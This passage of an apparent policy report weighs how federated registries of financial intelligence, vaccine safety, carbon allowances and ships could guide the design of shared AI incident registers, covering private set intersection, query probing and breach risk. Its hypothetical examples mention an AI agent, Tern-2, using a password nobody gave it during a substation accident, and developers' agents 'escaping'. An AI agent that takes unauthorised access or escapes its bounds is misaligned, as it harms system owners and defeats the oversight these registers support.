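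The matches are approximate, which helps when two banks spell a name differently but also produces false hits. Suppose a filter wrongly matches one name in every 1,000, and a unit checks 50,000 names, of which 20 are on the other unit's list. It will get about 50 false hits and 20 true ones, so roughly 70% of its hits will be wrong. A stricter filter would produce fewer false hits but miss more misspelled names. A hit is therefore a reason to send a request and should not count as evidence against anyone.

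AI registers would have less trouble with false hits, because they would check dozens of companies rather than thousands of people. They would more often miss a true match, for example when one country records a developer and another records its subsidiary, though shared company codes would help.

Uneven use has been a bigger problem for FIU.net than its error rate. The European Commission's *Assessing the framework for cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units* (2019) reports that 18 of the EU's 28 units were using Ma3tch in December 2017, up from 15 that February, and that the number of filters rose from 90 at the end of 2016 to 126 in April 2018. If both units have to take part in a match, 18 units cover only 153 of the 378 possible pairs, or about 40%, so an investigator who got no hits could conclude very little.

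Units also volunteered little information. In 2018, 16 countries sent fewer than 100 reports each through FIU.net's function for sharing material relevant to another country, and six did not use the function at all. The law already required them to share such reports, but they disagreed about what counted as relevant. Units answered direct requests more dependably. Most replied within a month, and five took a week or less on average. The Commission still thought this slow, since other EU authorities usually exchange information within a few days.

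Yet the units did not want a central office to take over. When the Commission asked about a single contact point for all suspicious transaction reports, they objected that translation could delay urgent decisions, such as freezing money. They also feared losing the trust they had built with banks. The six governments later had a similar fear about the EU's incident portal.

### Who runs the network

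A federated system still needs an operator, and FIU.net's operator has changed repeatedly. The Commission helped fund the network until 2015. Europol, the EU's police agency, began hosting it in January 2016 to give it stable funding, but the software needed an upgrade and kept failing. Four financial intelligence units told the Commission that they used a worldwide network, the Egmont Secure Web, as readily as FIU.net.

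Data protection authorities also discussed Europol's role through the Europol Cooperation Board, where they coordinate their supervision of the agency. The board's *Activity Report 2019-2020* (2020) records discussions of FIU.net at three of its four meetings, including discussion of a plan to move the network into Europol's own messaging system, SIENA. By 2024 the Commission was managing FIU.net instead of Europol.

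A new version of FIU.net, the EU's platform for sharing financial crime intelligence, went live on 3 February 2025, according to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025). The European Union's *Article 73 Transitional management of FIU.net* (2024) gives the Commission until 10 July 2027 to hand over the network to the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). AMLA's *2025 Annual Report Key Achievements* (2026) mentions work on the transfer.

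AMLA is trying to fix some of the older problems. In July 2026 it finished common templates for every kind of exchange between financial intelligence units and sent them to the Commission for adoption (AMLA, 2026). Full integration with FIU.net is due by July 2028, more than 20 years after the network started. AMLA also plans to review regularly how the units work and to mediate when two of them disagree. AI registers could avoid much of this trouble by agreeing on templates before they connect.

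AMLA will also run a central database of information about banks and other regulated firms, including risk assessments and sanctions. It should be fully operational in 2027, according to AMLA's *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026). AMLA deliberately limits it to supervisors. The financial intelligence units keep their own files, which contain suspicions about people who may be innocent. AI authorities could divide their records similarly, pooling fines and registrations but keeping unproven incident reports in national registers.

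### Comparing two lists without showing them

Suppose country A's register of developers under investigation contains Ostrel Systems and Calder Labs, and country B's contains Ostrel Systems and Veyra AI. Officials in country A want to know whether country B is investigating any of the same developers, but neither country wants to reveal the rest of its list.

They might first consider hashes. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code. The same text always produces the same code, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the code. Country A could send the hashes of its two names, and country B could look for them among the hashes of its own names.

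But country B can guess the names by hashing every AI company its officials have heard of and checking which codes match. An ordinary laptop can calculate millions of hashes a second, so they could test every name in a public directory of several million companies within seconds. Adding a secret word to each name before hashing would stop outsiders from guessing, but country B would need the same word to make its own codes, so it could still guess.

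Private set intersection prevents this by giving each register a secret number that it never sends to the other. A common version uses the mathematics of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. The registers agree on a prime number, and after every calculation they divide by it and keep only the remainder. With 47 as the prime, the comparison goes as follows:

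1. The registers agree on a public rule that turns each company's name into a number. Say Ostrel becomes 6, Calder becomes 7 and Veyra becomes 9.
2. Country A chooses the secret number 3 and raises its numbers to that power. For Ostrel, 6³ = 216, which leaves a remainder of 28. For Calder, 7³ = 343, which leaves 14. Country A sends 28 and 14.
3. Country B chooses the secret number 5 and raises what it has received to that power. The 28 becomes 2 and the 14 becomes 3. Country B returns these in the same order.
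4. Country B also raises its own numbers to the fifth power. Ostrel's 6 becomes 21 and Veyra's 9 becomes 17. It sends these in random order.
5. Country A raises them to its own secret power, 3. The 21 becomes 2 and the 17 becomes 25.
6. Country A compares the results. Its own companies have become 2 and 3, and country B's have become 2 and 25. The 2 belongs to the first company on country A's list, so both registers contain Ostrel.

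This works because the powers can be applied in either order, so (6³)⁵ and (6⁵)³ are both 6¹⁵. Country A also learns that country B has one other company, but not which one. To check whether it was Veyra, its officials would have to raise Veyra's number, 9, to country B's secret power, which they do not know. Country B learns only that country A asked about two companies. If country B is also supposed to get the answer, country A has to share it, or the two countries can repeat the process with the roles reversed.

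With a prime as small as 47, anyone could find the secret numbers by trying every possibility. Real systems use primes with hundreds of digits, or a related kind of arithmetic on elliptic curves, where no publicly known method can find the secret numbers in a practical amount of time on today's computers.

Unlike a Ma3tch filter, the protocol finds only exact matches. It would turn "Ostrel Systems" and "Ostrel Systems Ltd" into unrelated numbers, so the registers would have to use identical company codes. It also reveals only that both countries list Ostrel, and does not add up the computation in their separate records.

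### Probing with a list of names

Country A can still cheat without breaking the cryptography by adding every AI developer it knows to its side of the comparison, whether or not they are in its own register. The protocol will then show which of them are in country B's register. Country A cannot test guesses on its own computer, as it could with plain hashes, but it can test as many as country B lets it submit.

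Officials trying names to see which are on file is a greater danger for AI registers than for criminal records. A snooping official would need to try hundreds of millions of names to cover everyone in Europe, but perhaps only a few dozen to cover every company that trains the most capable models. The answers could also be valuable, since a hit might reveal an investigation into a competitor of the company that the official's country favours.

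A limit on queries is the simplest defence. If each country could ask about only 10 companies a month, it would need four months to work through a list of 40. But four countries that cooperated could do it in one month, so the limit should also apply to the group's combined queries. A low limit could hinder the response to an emergency. While the source of the Hugging Face breach was unknown, for example, officials would have had a good reason to ask about every developer at once. The rules could allow such a search if officials first opened a case and told the other registers why they needed it.

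Logs make it possible to punish probing afterwards. With an ordinary hit/no-hit query, country B can record who asked, about which company and for what purpose. With private set intersection, its log would contain only the numbers 28 and 14, which it cannot match to names. Country A would have to keep its list of names and its secret number for an independent auditor. The auditor could repeat the calculation, confirm that Ostrel and Calder produce 28 and 14, and check that country A had an open case on each. If country A had added another name to the query, country B's log would contain an extra number. Country A should choose a new secret for each query, so that an audit of one does not expose the others.

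The auditor's files would then become a target, since they would reveal what each government was worried about. Auditing a random sample of queries would be safer than collecting all of them in one place.

The third defence is reciprocity, under which a country may query the others only if it answers their queries on the same terms. A government with many sensitive records would then have to accept some exposure of them in order to search everyone else's. The rule would do much less to restrain a government with an empty register, which has no records to expose.

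The terms should not require equal numbers of queries, because ECRIS traffic is very uneven for ordinary reasons. Between 2020 and 2024, Germany sent almost 4 million requests and received 198,000. Romania sent 19,400 and answered 901,000, partly because so many Romanians live elsewhere in the EU. AI queries would probably be just as uneven, since a few countries are home to most of the large developers. A better rule would suspend a country that left too many requests unanswered, though this would have little effect on countries that send few requests. Greece failed to answer 14% of the ECRIS requests it received, but it sent only 12 of its own in five years.

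### Records that no query can find

All of these methods search only what officials have recorded. According to the European Commission, between 2020 and 2024 Denmark did not notify other countries of about 43,300 convictions of their citizens (70% of the total), and Ireland did not notify them of 42,600 (63%). If a judge in a third country asks about one of those people, the home country may truthfully reply that it has no conviction on file. Estonia and Slovenia sent no updates to earlier notifications, so some existing records are probably out of date.

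An investigator who gets no reply at least knows that something may be wrong, but a false "no hit" gives no such sign, and private set intersection makes it especially easy to give one. Country B can leave Ostrel out of the comparison and send only Veyra's 17. Country A will find no match, just as it would if country B had never heard of Ostrel. An auditor could catch this by comparing country B's input with its register, but only if country B allowed the inspection and kept the record where the auditor could find it.

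No inspection of a register would help if the developer had never filed a formal report, as in the RubyGems case.

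## Vaccine and drug safety data held by competing health plans

Private matching can show that two registers list the same company, but finding out whether a certain kind of accident is becoming more common requires counting records across all the registers. American health agencies do this with insurers and hospitals that keep their own patient files. The agencies send out a computer program, and each organisation runs it on its own records and usually returns only summary results.

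Two systems monitor vaccine and drug safety using data held by competing health plans. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990. It has 13 member organisations, 11 of which supply patient records, according to HCSRN's *Vaccine Safety Datalink*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a much larger system, Sentinel, to monitor medicines it has already approved. Sentinel currently covers about 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

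The Datalink's members compete less than one might expect from their number. In 2012, six of its ten health plans were regional branches of Kaiser Permanente. Sentinel's methods have been tested with two large competing insurers, Humana and Anthem. *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers* describes a trial in which both converted their records to Sentinel's format, then each ran the same program behind its own firewall to find suitable patients.

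### Why the Datalink gave up its central file

For the Datalink's first ten years, each plan sent CDC an annual file with patients' names removed, and CDC merged the files into one database. Since 2001 the plans have kept their files on their own servers (Fahey, 2015, *The Pioneering Role of the Vaccine Safety Datalink Project*). A new contract in 2002 gave the plans ownership of all data generated after 2000, while CDC kept the older files.

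The Institute of Medicine's *Vaccine Safety Research, Data Access, and Public Trust* (2005) called the reasons for the new contract "unclear", but found that commercial secrecy had shaped the rules on access for outside researchers. The plans might not want competitors to learn about their customers or business practices. Removing patients' names does not solve that problem, because the data still show how many children a plan insures and how often they go to hospital.

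Fahey, who worked for the insurers' trade association, emphasises patient privacy and the plans' confidence that researchers would use the data only for approved studies. Rassen, Moran and colleagues (2012) interviewed Datalink researchers for *Evaluating Strategies for Data Sharing and Analyses in Distributed Data Settings* and add the practical benefit that CDC no longer had to secure and run a large data warehouse. All of these probably mattered, but nobody has shown that commercial rivalry was the main cause.

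The plans also had reasons to take part, since CDC funded the work and better vaccination records helped them remind doctors which children were due for an injection.

Moving the data did not immediately make the system faster, because until 2005 the plans still prepared their files only once a year. An analysis could therefore rely on data more than 18 months old. The system became faster when the plans began updating a smaller set of files every week. They could in principle have sent weekly files to a central database, though they might have been less willing to.

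### How a question travels to the data

FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* describes the basic procedure for Sentinel, and Rassen and colleagues give more detail from similar networks. A typical query goes as follows:

1. Each plan converts its records into a common data model, so that a vaccination date or a diagnosis has the same name and format everywhere.
2. Researchers at a coordinating centre write a program that defines whom to include, which medical events to count and over what period.
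3. Each plan runs the program on its own computers.
4. The plan's staff review the output. In a research network that includes the Datalink's plans, they release it only if it matches the approved study plan.
5. The coordinating centre checks the results for errors and combines them.

The FDA never gets direct access to the plans' records. In an example from Rassen and colleagues, one line of a plan's output shows only that 317 men aged 75 to 85 took a drug, had no history of cardiovascular disease and went 180 days without the event under study.

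Plans can return more or less than a count, depending on the question:

| What leaves the plan | What researchers gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One row per patient, without names | Freedom to try almost any analysis | A row may still identify someone |
| Counts of similar patients | Rates they can compare by age, sex and medical history | Small counts may identify someone |
| Partial sums for a statistical model | The same estimates as from pooled records | Each plan may need a skilled statistician |
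| Each plan's finished estimate | A simple way to combine results | Errors are hard to find |

Sharing individual patients' data without names comes close to pooling. Humana and Anthem agreed to send such data to a university in the later part of their trial. A network can therefore keep its main records separate and still pool a small part of them for one study.

### A vaccine that doubled the risk of seizures

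The Datalink's best-known success concerns ProQuad, a vaccine that protects children against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox with one injection. The United States licensed it in 2005, and the Datalink monitored it in its routine checks on new vaccines. In these checks, the plans report how many people had the vaccine each week and how many then had particular medical problems, broken down by age and sex.

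Researchers already knew that the older measles, mumps and rubella vaccine slightly raised the risk of seizures, so they compared children who had ProQuad with children who had the older vaccine and a separate chickenpox injection. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, reports that the risk was 1.98 times as high after ProQuad (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). The seizures peaked seven to ten days after vaccination, and almost all of them occurred with fever.

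The plans had to combine their counts because a single plan might record too few seizures to distinguish a real difference in risk from chance. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in 10,000 children have a seizure after separate injections and 10 in 10,000 after the combined one. In a plan with 4,000 children in each group, the expected counts would be two and four seizures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across ten such plans, the expected counts would be 20 and 40, a difference much harder to dismiss as chance.

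Further analyses confirmed the result. CDC then recommended separate injections for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless a parent preferred the combined vaccine.

Davis does not give the number of children in the comparison or the time it took to detect the problem. A second case from 2005 better shows the system's speed. Soon after a new meningitis vaccine, Menactra, went on sale, a few recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The Datalink was already monitoring the vaccine and had detected no increase in cases. It detected none over the next few weeks either, and vaccination continued. Too few people had received the vaccine to prove that it was safe, but officials did not have to wait for the following year's file.

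Weekly checks can produce false alarms. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. The real checks use overlapping data, so the chance would be lower, but still far too high. The Datalink therefore uses a test that limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

### The price of leaving records where they are

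The Datalink cost CDC about $13 million in 2004. Health Data Management's *FDA post-market surveillance system enters next phase* reports a five-year, $220 million contract ($44 million a year) to run and develop Sentinel. These sums also pay for research, so they do not show how much more a distributed system costs than a pooled one.

A European network that studies medicines in pregnancy has used both central and distributed designs. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases* (2026) finds that a study using the central database costs less to add and needs only one statistical programmer and one ethics approval, while a distributed study needs approval at every centre. However, the network cannot send some linked health records across borders, so it cannot study those records centrally.

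Much of the work goes into the common data model, because programmers have to keep translating each plan's records as the plan buys new software or adopts new codes. Rassen and colleagues found that only about 12 programmers in the country prepared the Datalink's files. A coder's mistake at one plan can look like a dangerous side effect. Of ten warnings the Datalink investigated over three years, only the ProQuad one led to a change in national policy. The other nine had causes such as data errors and changes in coding.

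Better record-keeping can also produce misleading results. When Davis and his colleagues tested their method on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, although earlier trials had suggested the opposite. The plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years. The researchers noticed the trend only after examining the basic data from each plan. AI registers would have to watch for the same error, because a developer that improves its monitoring will find more incidents than one that does little monitoring.

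Record holders can also refuse access. Under the rules in force in 2005, an outsider who wanted to repeat a published Datalink study needed approval from the ethics board of every plan involved, so one refusal made it impossible to repeat the full analysis. Outsiders could not use data from after 2000 for new studies. The Institute of Medicine doubted that confidentiality alone justified these limits, since outsiders already had to work inside a secure data centre.

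The plans had some reason for caution. NBC DFW reports that Kaiser Permanente's Northern California branch complained about two researchers who had visited the centre in 2003 and 2004. According to the complaint, they had permission to study one vaccine's side effects but began comparing autism rates instead. A plan that runs each program itself can spot such a change before it releases any results.

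Governments can make refusals less likely. When national insurers helped monitor the 2009 swine flu vaccine, the project counted as public health surveillance instead of research. Fahey says this classification removed administrative barriers and brought insurers in faster. A law on AI incidents could similarly specify which questions a record holder must answer and how quickly.

Small counts are harder to deal with, because they may identify a patient. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes, requires each reported group to contain at least 11 people. If ten plans each had six patients with a rare reaction, the rule would remove all 60 cases. Plans could merge small groups to reach 11, but researchers might then be unable to tell whether infants were at greater risk than older children.

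Summaries also limit follow-up questions. If researchers see an unexpected result and want to know whether the patients were taking another drug, they may have to write a new program and ask every plan to run it. Rassen and colleagues warned that the method they recommended might not suit open-ended searches. The FDA has since added such searches to its routine work. By the end of 2024, these searches had produced two alerts that the agency investigated and closed without a full evaluation, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025).

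Some drug safety questions require better records, wherever those records are held. The FDA could not use Sentinel's insurance claims to check whether certain diabetes drugs caused acute pancreatitis, because the claims did not reliably identify the condition, and pooling them would not have fixed this. Researchers later used detailed medical records and found an increased risk unlikely.

Despite these limits, regulators use Sentinel's results. The FDA counts 784 completed analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 drug label changes and one product withdrawal, among other decisions. Sentinel's design may still change. In *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026), the FDA asked companies about a "Data Broker-led model" for obtaining data in the next version.

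### Where the comparison with AI fails

Health plans record what happens when their members use other companies' products. If Merck's vaccine causes seizures, an insurer has little reason to hide it and may have to pay for the treatment. An AI developer that answers a query about its own agents, however, may be supplying evidence against itself. The query program could run correctly and still return a false answer, because the developer controls the logs it reads.

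Insurers face a similar conflict of interest because American law transfers money from insurers with healthier customers to those with sicker ones, which gives each insurer a reason to make its customers look sicker. CDT's *Decentralizing Analysis Health Data* cites a 2011 recommendation that the government check whether data left with insurers would be reliable enough for these transfers. An insurer that reports reliably on vaccine safety could still be unreliable about how sick its customers are.

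The companies that use AI are a closer match for the health plans. After the substation accident in country B, the energy regulator could send every electricity company that uses Tern-2 a program that counts how often the agent used a password nobody had given it. Each company would return that count and the number of tasks the agent had performed, so that the regulator could compare rates. This would require a common format for agents' logs, and a company that had stored its passwords carelessly might prefer not to answer.

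Counts would protect developers much less than they protect patients. Suppose Ostrel, Calder and Veyra are the only three developers in a network, and it publishes a total of 15 escapes by their agents. Ostrel knows that four were its own, so the other two had 11 between them. If Calder has disclosed nine, Ostrel can work out that Veyra had two. A rule that each group must contain at least 11 developers would prevent this, but there may not be 11 developers of the most capable models.

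Hiding the developer would also defeat much of the purpose. Datalink researchers could name ProQuad without revealing which child had a seizure or which plan insured the child. With AI, the company that holds the records often also makes the product, so regulators cannot warn the public about the product without identifying the source of the data.

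## Carbon allowance thefts and the merger of Europe's national registries

From 2005, each country in the EU's emissions trading system kept its own registry of carbon allowances, and a central log connected them. Thieves stole several million allowances before the EU moved the accounts into a single registry in June 2012.

An allowance is the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. The EU limits the total number of allowances, and more than 11,000 industrial sites must hand in enough each year to cover their emissions. Companies that need more can buy them from companies with some to spare. Allowances exist only as registry entries, so anyone who gets into an account can try to sell the allowances in it.

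### What the central log checked

If a company in Romania sold allowances to one in Italy, an employee would log in to the Romanian registry and order the transfer. The transfer then had to pass through the Community Independent Transaction Log, run by the European Commission. EU Climate Dialogues' *Ensuring data flow* (2024) explains that a log of this kind checks that a transfer is valid, forwards it to the receiving registry and checks that both sides have recorded it properly. If the automated check found an irregularity, the countries could not register the transfer until they had resolved it.

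The log could catch accounting errors, such as mismatched records of a transfer between two registries, but it was less useful when a government did something unwise that the rules allowed. Sartor (2011), in *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS*, describes how Hungary resold carbon credits that a Hungarian company had already used to cover its emissions. Hungary said it had told the buyer not to use them in the EU system again, but they still ended up back in European accounts, where companies traded them as if they were valid. The Commission then required every registry to keep used credits in an account from which nobody could resell them.

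### The thefts of 2010 and 2011

In January 2010 a few German account holders answered a fake email asking for their login details. The attackers probably targeted 17 registries, according to CMCC's *Hacker attacks the European Union's carbon registries*. That November, thieves made ten unauthorised transfers from two Romanian accounts belonging to the cement company Holcim, according to AFP's *Romania probes carbon credits theft from Swiss Holcim* (2011). More attacks followed in January 2011. Mondo Visione's *Emissions Trading* (2011) gives the Commission's estimate of how many allowances the thieves took, and JD Supra (2011) gives their value.

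| Date | Registries robbed | Allowances taken | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Mainly Germany | About 250,000 in Germany | About €3 million in all |
| 16 November 2010 | Romania | 1.6 million | €24 million |
| January 2011 | Austria, the Czech Republic, Greece and others | About 2 million | Up to $37.7 million |

Accounts of the January 2011 attacks disagree about the other countries. Sartor adds Romania and Italy, while JD Supra adds Estonia and Poland.

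The thieves took less than 0.02% of all allowances that month. Tax fraud cost far more. The European Court of Auditors cites a Europol estimate of about €5 billion in losses between June 2008 and December 2009. Fraudsters opened accounts, bought allowances abroad free of value-added tax, resold them with the tax added and disappeared with the money.

On the evening of 19 January 2011, the Commission suspended transfers in every national registry. Companies could still receive new allowances and hand in those they owed, and trade in contracts for later delivery continued. The suspension stopped only trades for immediate delivery, which had made up less than a fifth of the market in 2010.

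Each registry could reopen once it had shown the Commission that it met minimum security requirements. The registries of France, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and the United Kingdom were among the first to reopen. Spain's was the seventh, on 16 February, according to the European Commission's *Update on transitional measure* (2011). BusinessGreen's *Investors urge swift security fix for "limping" emissions trading platform* reports that the Commission took three months to end the suspension.

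The registries' security had differed widely. After the German thefts, the EU approved rules on checking the identity of new account holders and closing suspicious accounts. The rules became binding in October 2010, but by 24 January 2011 only half of the 27 member states' registries had applied them. Sartor writes that the countries robbed that month were understood to be among those that had not. If thieves had picked five registries at random, the chance that all five would have been in that group was about 2%.

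But the new rules would mainly have made it harder to open an account to receive stolen allowances, possibly in a different country from the victim's. They would not have stopped someone from hijacking an existing account. A registry that was slow to apply them may simply have been careless about security in general.

### Why the log accepted the stolen allowances

A thief with Holcim's login could send the same order as a Holcim employee. Holcim's account was real and held the allowances, and the receiving accounts in Italy and Liechtenstein were real too. The log compared registry entries, so it could not detect who had sent the order.

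After the first thefts, the Commission stressed that nobody had compromised the log, according to Energy Risk's *European Commission takes action over EU ETS fraud*. This was probably true, but it didn't help the victims. The Romanian registry blamed the account holder, according to OPCOM (2010), Romania's energy exchange.

Within hours, the Holcim allowances had passed through more accounts (*Holcim mulls next move after EU court rejects carbon theft lawsuit*). Eight days after the theft, Holcim asked the Commission to freeze them. The Commission replied that it had no power to block them and later called them "legally valid compliance instruments". The EU's highest court, the CJEU, sided with the Commission in the *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 7 April 2016* (2016). The rules let the Commission suspend access to a whole registry if there was a risk to the system, but did not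 let it block one company's stolen allowances.

Each allowance had a serial number, so investigators could in theory follow it from account to account. But the transfer data were confidential for five years. On 7 April 2011 the EU's anti-fraud office sent Romanian prosecutors 300 gigabytes of data about the case, and on the same day the Commission again refused to tell Holcim where its allowances had gone. Holcim recovered about 600,000 of them and valued the rest at about €15 million.

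AI registers should have rules on who can freeze an entry before anyone needs to. If an intruder in country B's register changed the number of operations for Tern-2, and other countries relied on the false figure, someone would need the power to mark that entry as suspect without disconnecting country B.

### A single registry with national gatekeepers

The EU had already decided on the merger in 2009, to simplify the system and make it easier to link with carbon markets elsewhere. The Commission now runs the Union Registry, and a successor to the old log still checks every transfer. National officials continue to open and manage the accounts.

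The auditors found in 2015 that France and the United Kingdom investigated applicants thoroughly, but that most of the countries they examined did not refuse applicants even when the rules gave them grounds to. They heard of only three refusals, one in Germany and two in France. The EU had no permanent list of rejected applicants, and countries did not tell one another about applications they had put on hold as suspicious. A criminal could therefore apply in the least careful country and, once accepted, trade with accounts everywhere.

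The merger also made suspicious transfers harder to study in some ways. National officials lost direct access to their own registry databases and could not see other countries' sections. About ten countries built shared tools outside the registry to help their officials. The Commission held all the data, but confidentiality and data protection rules kept it from using the data fully, and it had no legal basis for monitoring transfers.

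If Ostrel's agents broke into systems in four countries, all four reports could be in one database without anyone having permission to compare them. For analysts to look for patterns across incidents, the treaty or law that creates the pooled database would have to specify who they are and what they may search for.

### Better controls or a better design?

In 2011 the EU required more thorough identity checks and let officials refuse applicants under investigation for fraud or money laundering. According to *Union Registry*, a guide from Germany's emissions trading authority (DEHSt), most accounts in the Union Registry now need at least two authorised people, and one can start a transfer for another to approve. A thief would need both people's logins to make a transfer from an account set up this way.

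Sartor also lists proposals to send a code to the user's phone and to delay each transfer by several hours. A delay gives a company time to cancel a fraudulent transfer if someone is watching the account.

Prevention matters because a completed theft is still hard to undo. Later registry rules, in a text published by Lexaris, protect good-faith buyers of allowances and rule out reversing completed transfers.

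Security seems to have improved. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Emissions Trading System* (2015) notes "a marked reduction in reported incidents". But in its annual report for 2013, the Commission's climate department could not give reasonable assurance that the existing measures would stop future attacks.

Less evidence is available about more recent years. The registry is still an attractive target, since the EU's carbon markets were worth €777 billion in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms drive majority of EU carbon market activity in 2025* (2026). Account holders may also misuse their own accounts. *EU ETS detecting, preventing and fighting money laundering in emissions trading* (2023), a study from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), estimated from a survey that about 3,300 transfer patterns over two years would justify suspicion of money laundering. This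 estimate is rough because only a third of the people contacted replied.

The controls probably contributed more than the merger to the fall in thefts. The auditors date the serious incidents to 2008–2011, and the accounts did not move until June 2012. For about a year before then, the registries were still separate but had to meet the minimum requirements. That period is too short to settle the matter, especially as publicity and police investigations may also have deterred thieves.

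A single registry made it easier to keep standards up, because the Commission could add a control once for everyone. In 2010 it had approved rules and then waited for each country to apply them. The 2011 suspension also enforced standards, but across separate registries, because countries had to fix their registries before their companies could trade again. Ten had done so within about a month. A federation of AI registers could similarly refuse to answer queries from any register that had not passed a security check.

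### The arithmetic of a breach

Suppose 27 countries each keep a register with an equal share of the world's AI records, and each register independently has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. Suppose also that an intruder who gets into a register can copy everything in it. The chance of at least one breach in a given year is 1 − 0.98^27, or about 42%.

Twenty-seven separate registers, each with a 2% chance of being breached in a year, have the same expected loss as one pool with a 2% chance of losing everything. Each breach of a separate register exposes only 1/27 of the records, so the expected share exposed in a year is 27 × 0.02 × 1/27, which is 2%. The separate registers would suffer a small breach roughly every two years, while the pool would suffer a total one about every 50 years.

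The table compares these two cases with three others, all invented:

| Arrangement | Chance of any breach in a year | Expected share of records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 separate registers, 2% risk each | 42% | 2% |
| One pool, 2% risk | 2% | 2% |
| 27 registers, where a login to one opens all | 42% | 42% |
| The same, but each other register stops the intruder after 5% of its records | 42% | 4% |
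| One pool that attracts stronger attackers, 10% risk | 10% | 10% |

The third row is the worst because an intruder with one stolen login could request every record held by the other 26 registers. If query limits blocked these unusual requests after each register had released 5% of its records, the expected loss would fall from 42% to about 4%.

When registers trust each other this much, one careless member can expose all the others. Suppose 26 registers each have a 1% risk of a break-in. The chance that an intruder gets into at least one of them, and so into all, is 1 − 0.99^26, or 23%. If they admit a country whose register has a 28% risk, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^26 × 0.72, or about 45%. The average risk per register is still only 2%, so it is a poor measure of the risk to the whole system.

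A pool avoids this only if everyone with access to it is equally careful. It may also attract more capable attackers, since a foreign intelligence service might ignore a small country's register but spend years trying to get into a database with every developer's secrets. In the last row, this raises the pool's risk from 2% to 10%, and its expected loss rises with it. Better security could instead lower the risk, since one large team may protect a database better than 27 small ones. At a 0.5% risk, the pool's expected loss would be a quarter of that of the separate registers.

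Merging the carbon registries probably added little of this risk, because the central log already recorded every transfer. The EU's financial supervisors found much the same with their proposed incident hub. Most AI registers would have no central copy of their data before a merger.

The least realistic assumption is that breaches of different registries are independent. Registries that run the same software may share a flaw, and a thief who succeeds in one country will try the next, as happened at several registries in January 2011. If all 27 were always breached together, they would be no safer than the pooled registry.

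### When the thief wants to read the record

Someone who steals carbon allowances has to move them to another account and sell them, which gives the victim several chances to stop or detect the theft. A second person can refuse to approve the transfer, the account balance falls, and the allowances can be traced by their serial numbers.

Someone can steal Ostrel's training methods just by reading them, which leaves the entry in place, so Ostrel and country A may never notice. A rule that two people must approve every transfer would not help unless it also covered viewing or downloading records. Officials would have to apply it selectively, perhaps to full training-run records and bulk downloads, because approving all of one another's searches would take up much of their day.

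The damage is also harder to reverse. Holcim got back more than a third of its allowances, but if a competitor learned how Ostrel trained Tern-2, Ostrel could not undo the disclosure. Freezing the entry afterwards would help only if the intruder had altered it, and records designed to reveal tampering would make alterations easier for officials to spot.

The surest way to protect the most sensitive details is not to collect them, as McKernon and colleagues chose to do. A carbon registry cannot do this, because an account is useless without the allowances in it.

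## Ship registers and owners who choose or forge their flag

A shipowner can get a misleading record more easily than the carbon thieves, who had to break into someone else's account. The owner can, for example, register the ship in a country that makes few checks or buy forged papers from a website that poses as a government office. In November 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, put the number of ships flying false flags at 587 (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*).

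Ship owners have chosen or forged their flags in a system much like the shared index described for AI. Each country keeps its own ship register, every large merchant ship has a permanent number, and a central database records the ship's flag.

### How a ship gets a nationality

A ship on the high seas is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each country decide which ships to register. The convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and country, but IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* explains that no binding international rules govern the registration process. A 1986 treaty would have set such rules, but to take effect it needed 40 countries with more than a quarter of the world's tonnage, and only 15 had joined by March 2020.

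Some countries register only ships with a local owner or crew. Others run open registries, often called flags of convenience, which accept foreign owners. *Flags of inconvenience* (Raghunandan and Wickenden, 2025), a study for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), reports that owners choose these registries for their low fees, light rules and quick paperwork, and that the countries earn income from them. Choosing such a flag is legal, and more than half of the world's shipping capacity sails under one.

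In return, the flag state is supposed to police the ship wherever it goes. It must survey the ship before registering it and enforce safety, environmental and crew rules afterwards. It must also hold an inquiry when an accident on the high seas kills or seriously injures foreigners or badly damages the environment, according to the treaty text in IMO's *Selected Bibliography Of UNCLOS Requirements And Recommendations Related To Marine Safety Investigation*. Many flag states delegate the technical checks to classification societies, private bodies that inspect hulls and machinery. Some states also hire a company to run the register.

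A small country may register hundreds of tankers that never visit its ports. It has little opportunity to inspect them and little reason to be strict, since their owners can move them to another register.

### Changing flags and inventing them

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted Russia's oil trade and later sanctioned individual tankers. Much of Russia's oil now travels in a "shadow fleet". The Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026) describes these ships as mostly old, with hidden owners and no mainstream insurance.

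Many open registries remove a ship once it is sanctioned, so its owner has to find another flag. Raghunandan and Wickenden found that 134 ships changed flag within three months of being sanctioned, and 85 changed at least twice within six months. The registered owner often changes too. All 33 shadow tankers in Oman's register got new owners in the first nine months of 2025, 30 of them in the same month as their new flag. Three companies in the United Arab Emirates owned 27 of these tankers and no other ships. Subsidiaries of Sovcomflot, a Russian shipping company, had previously managed all 27. An official searching current records for the old managers' names would have missed them.

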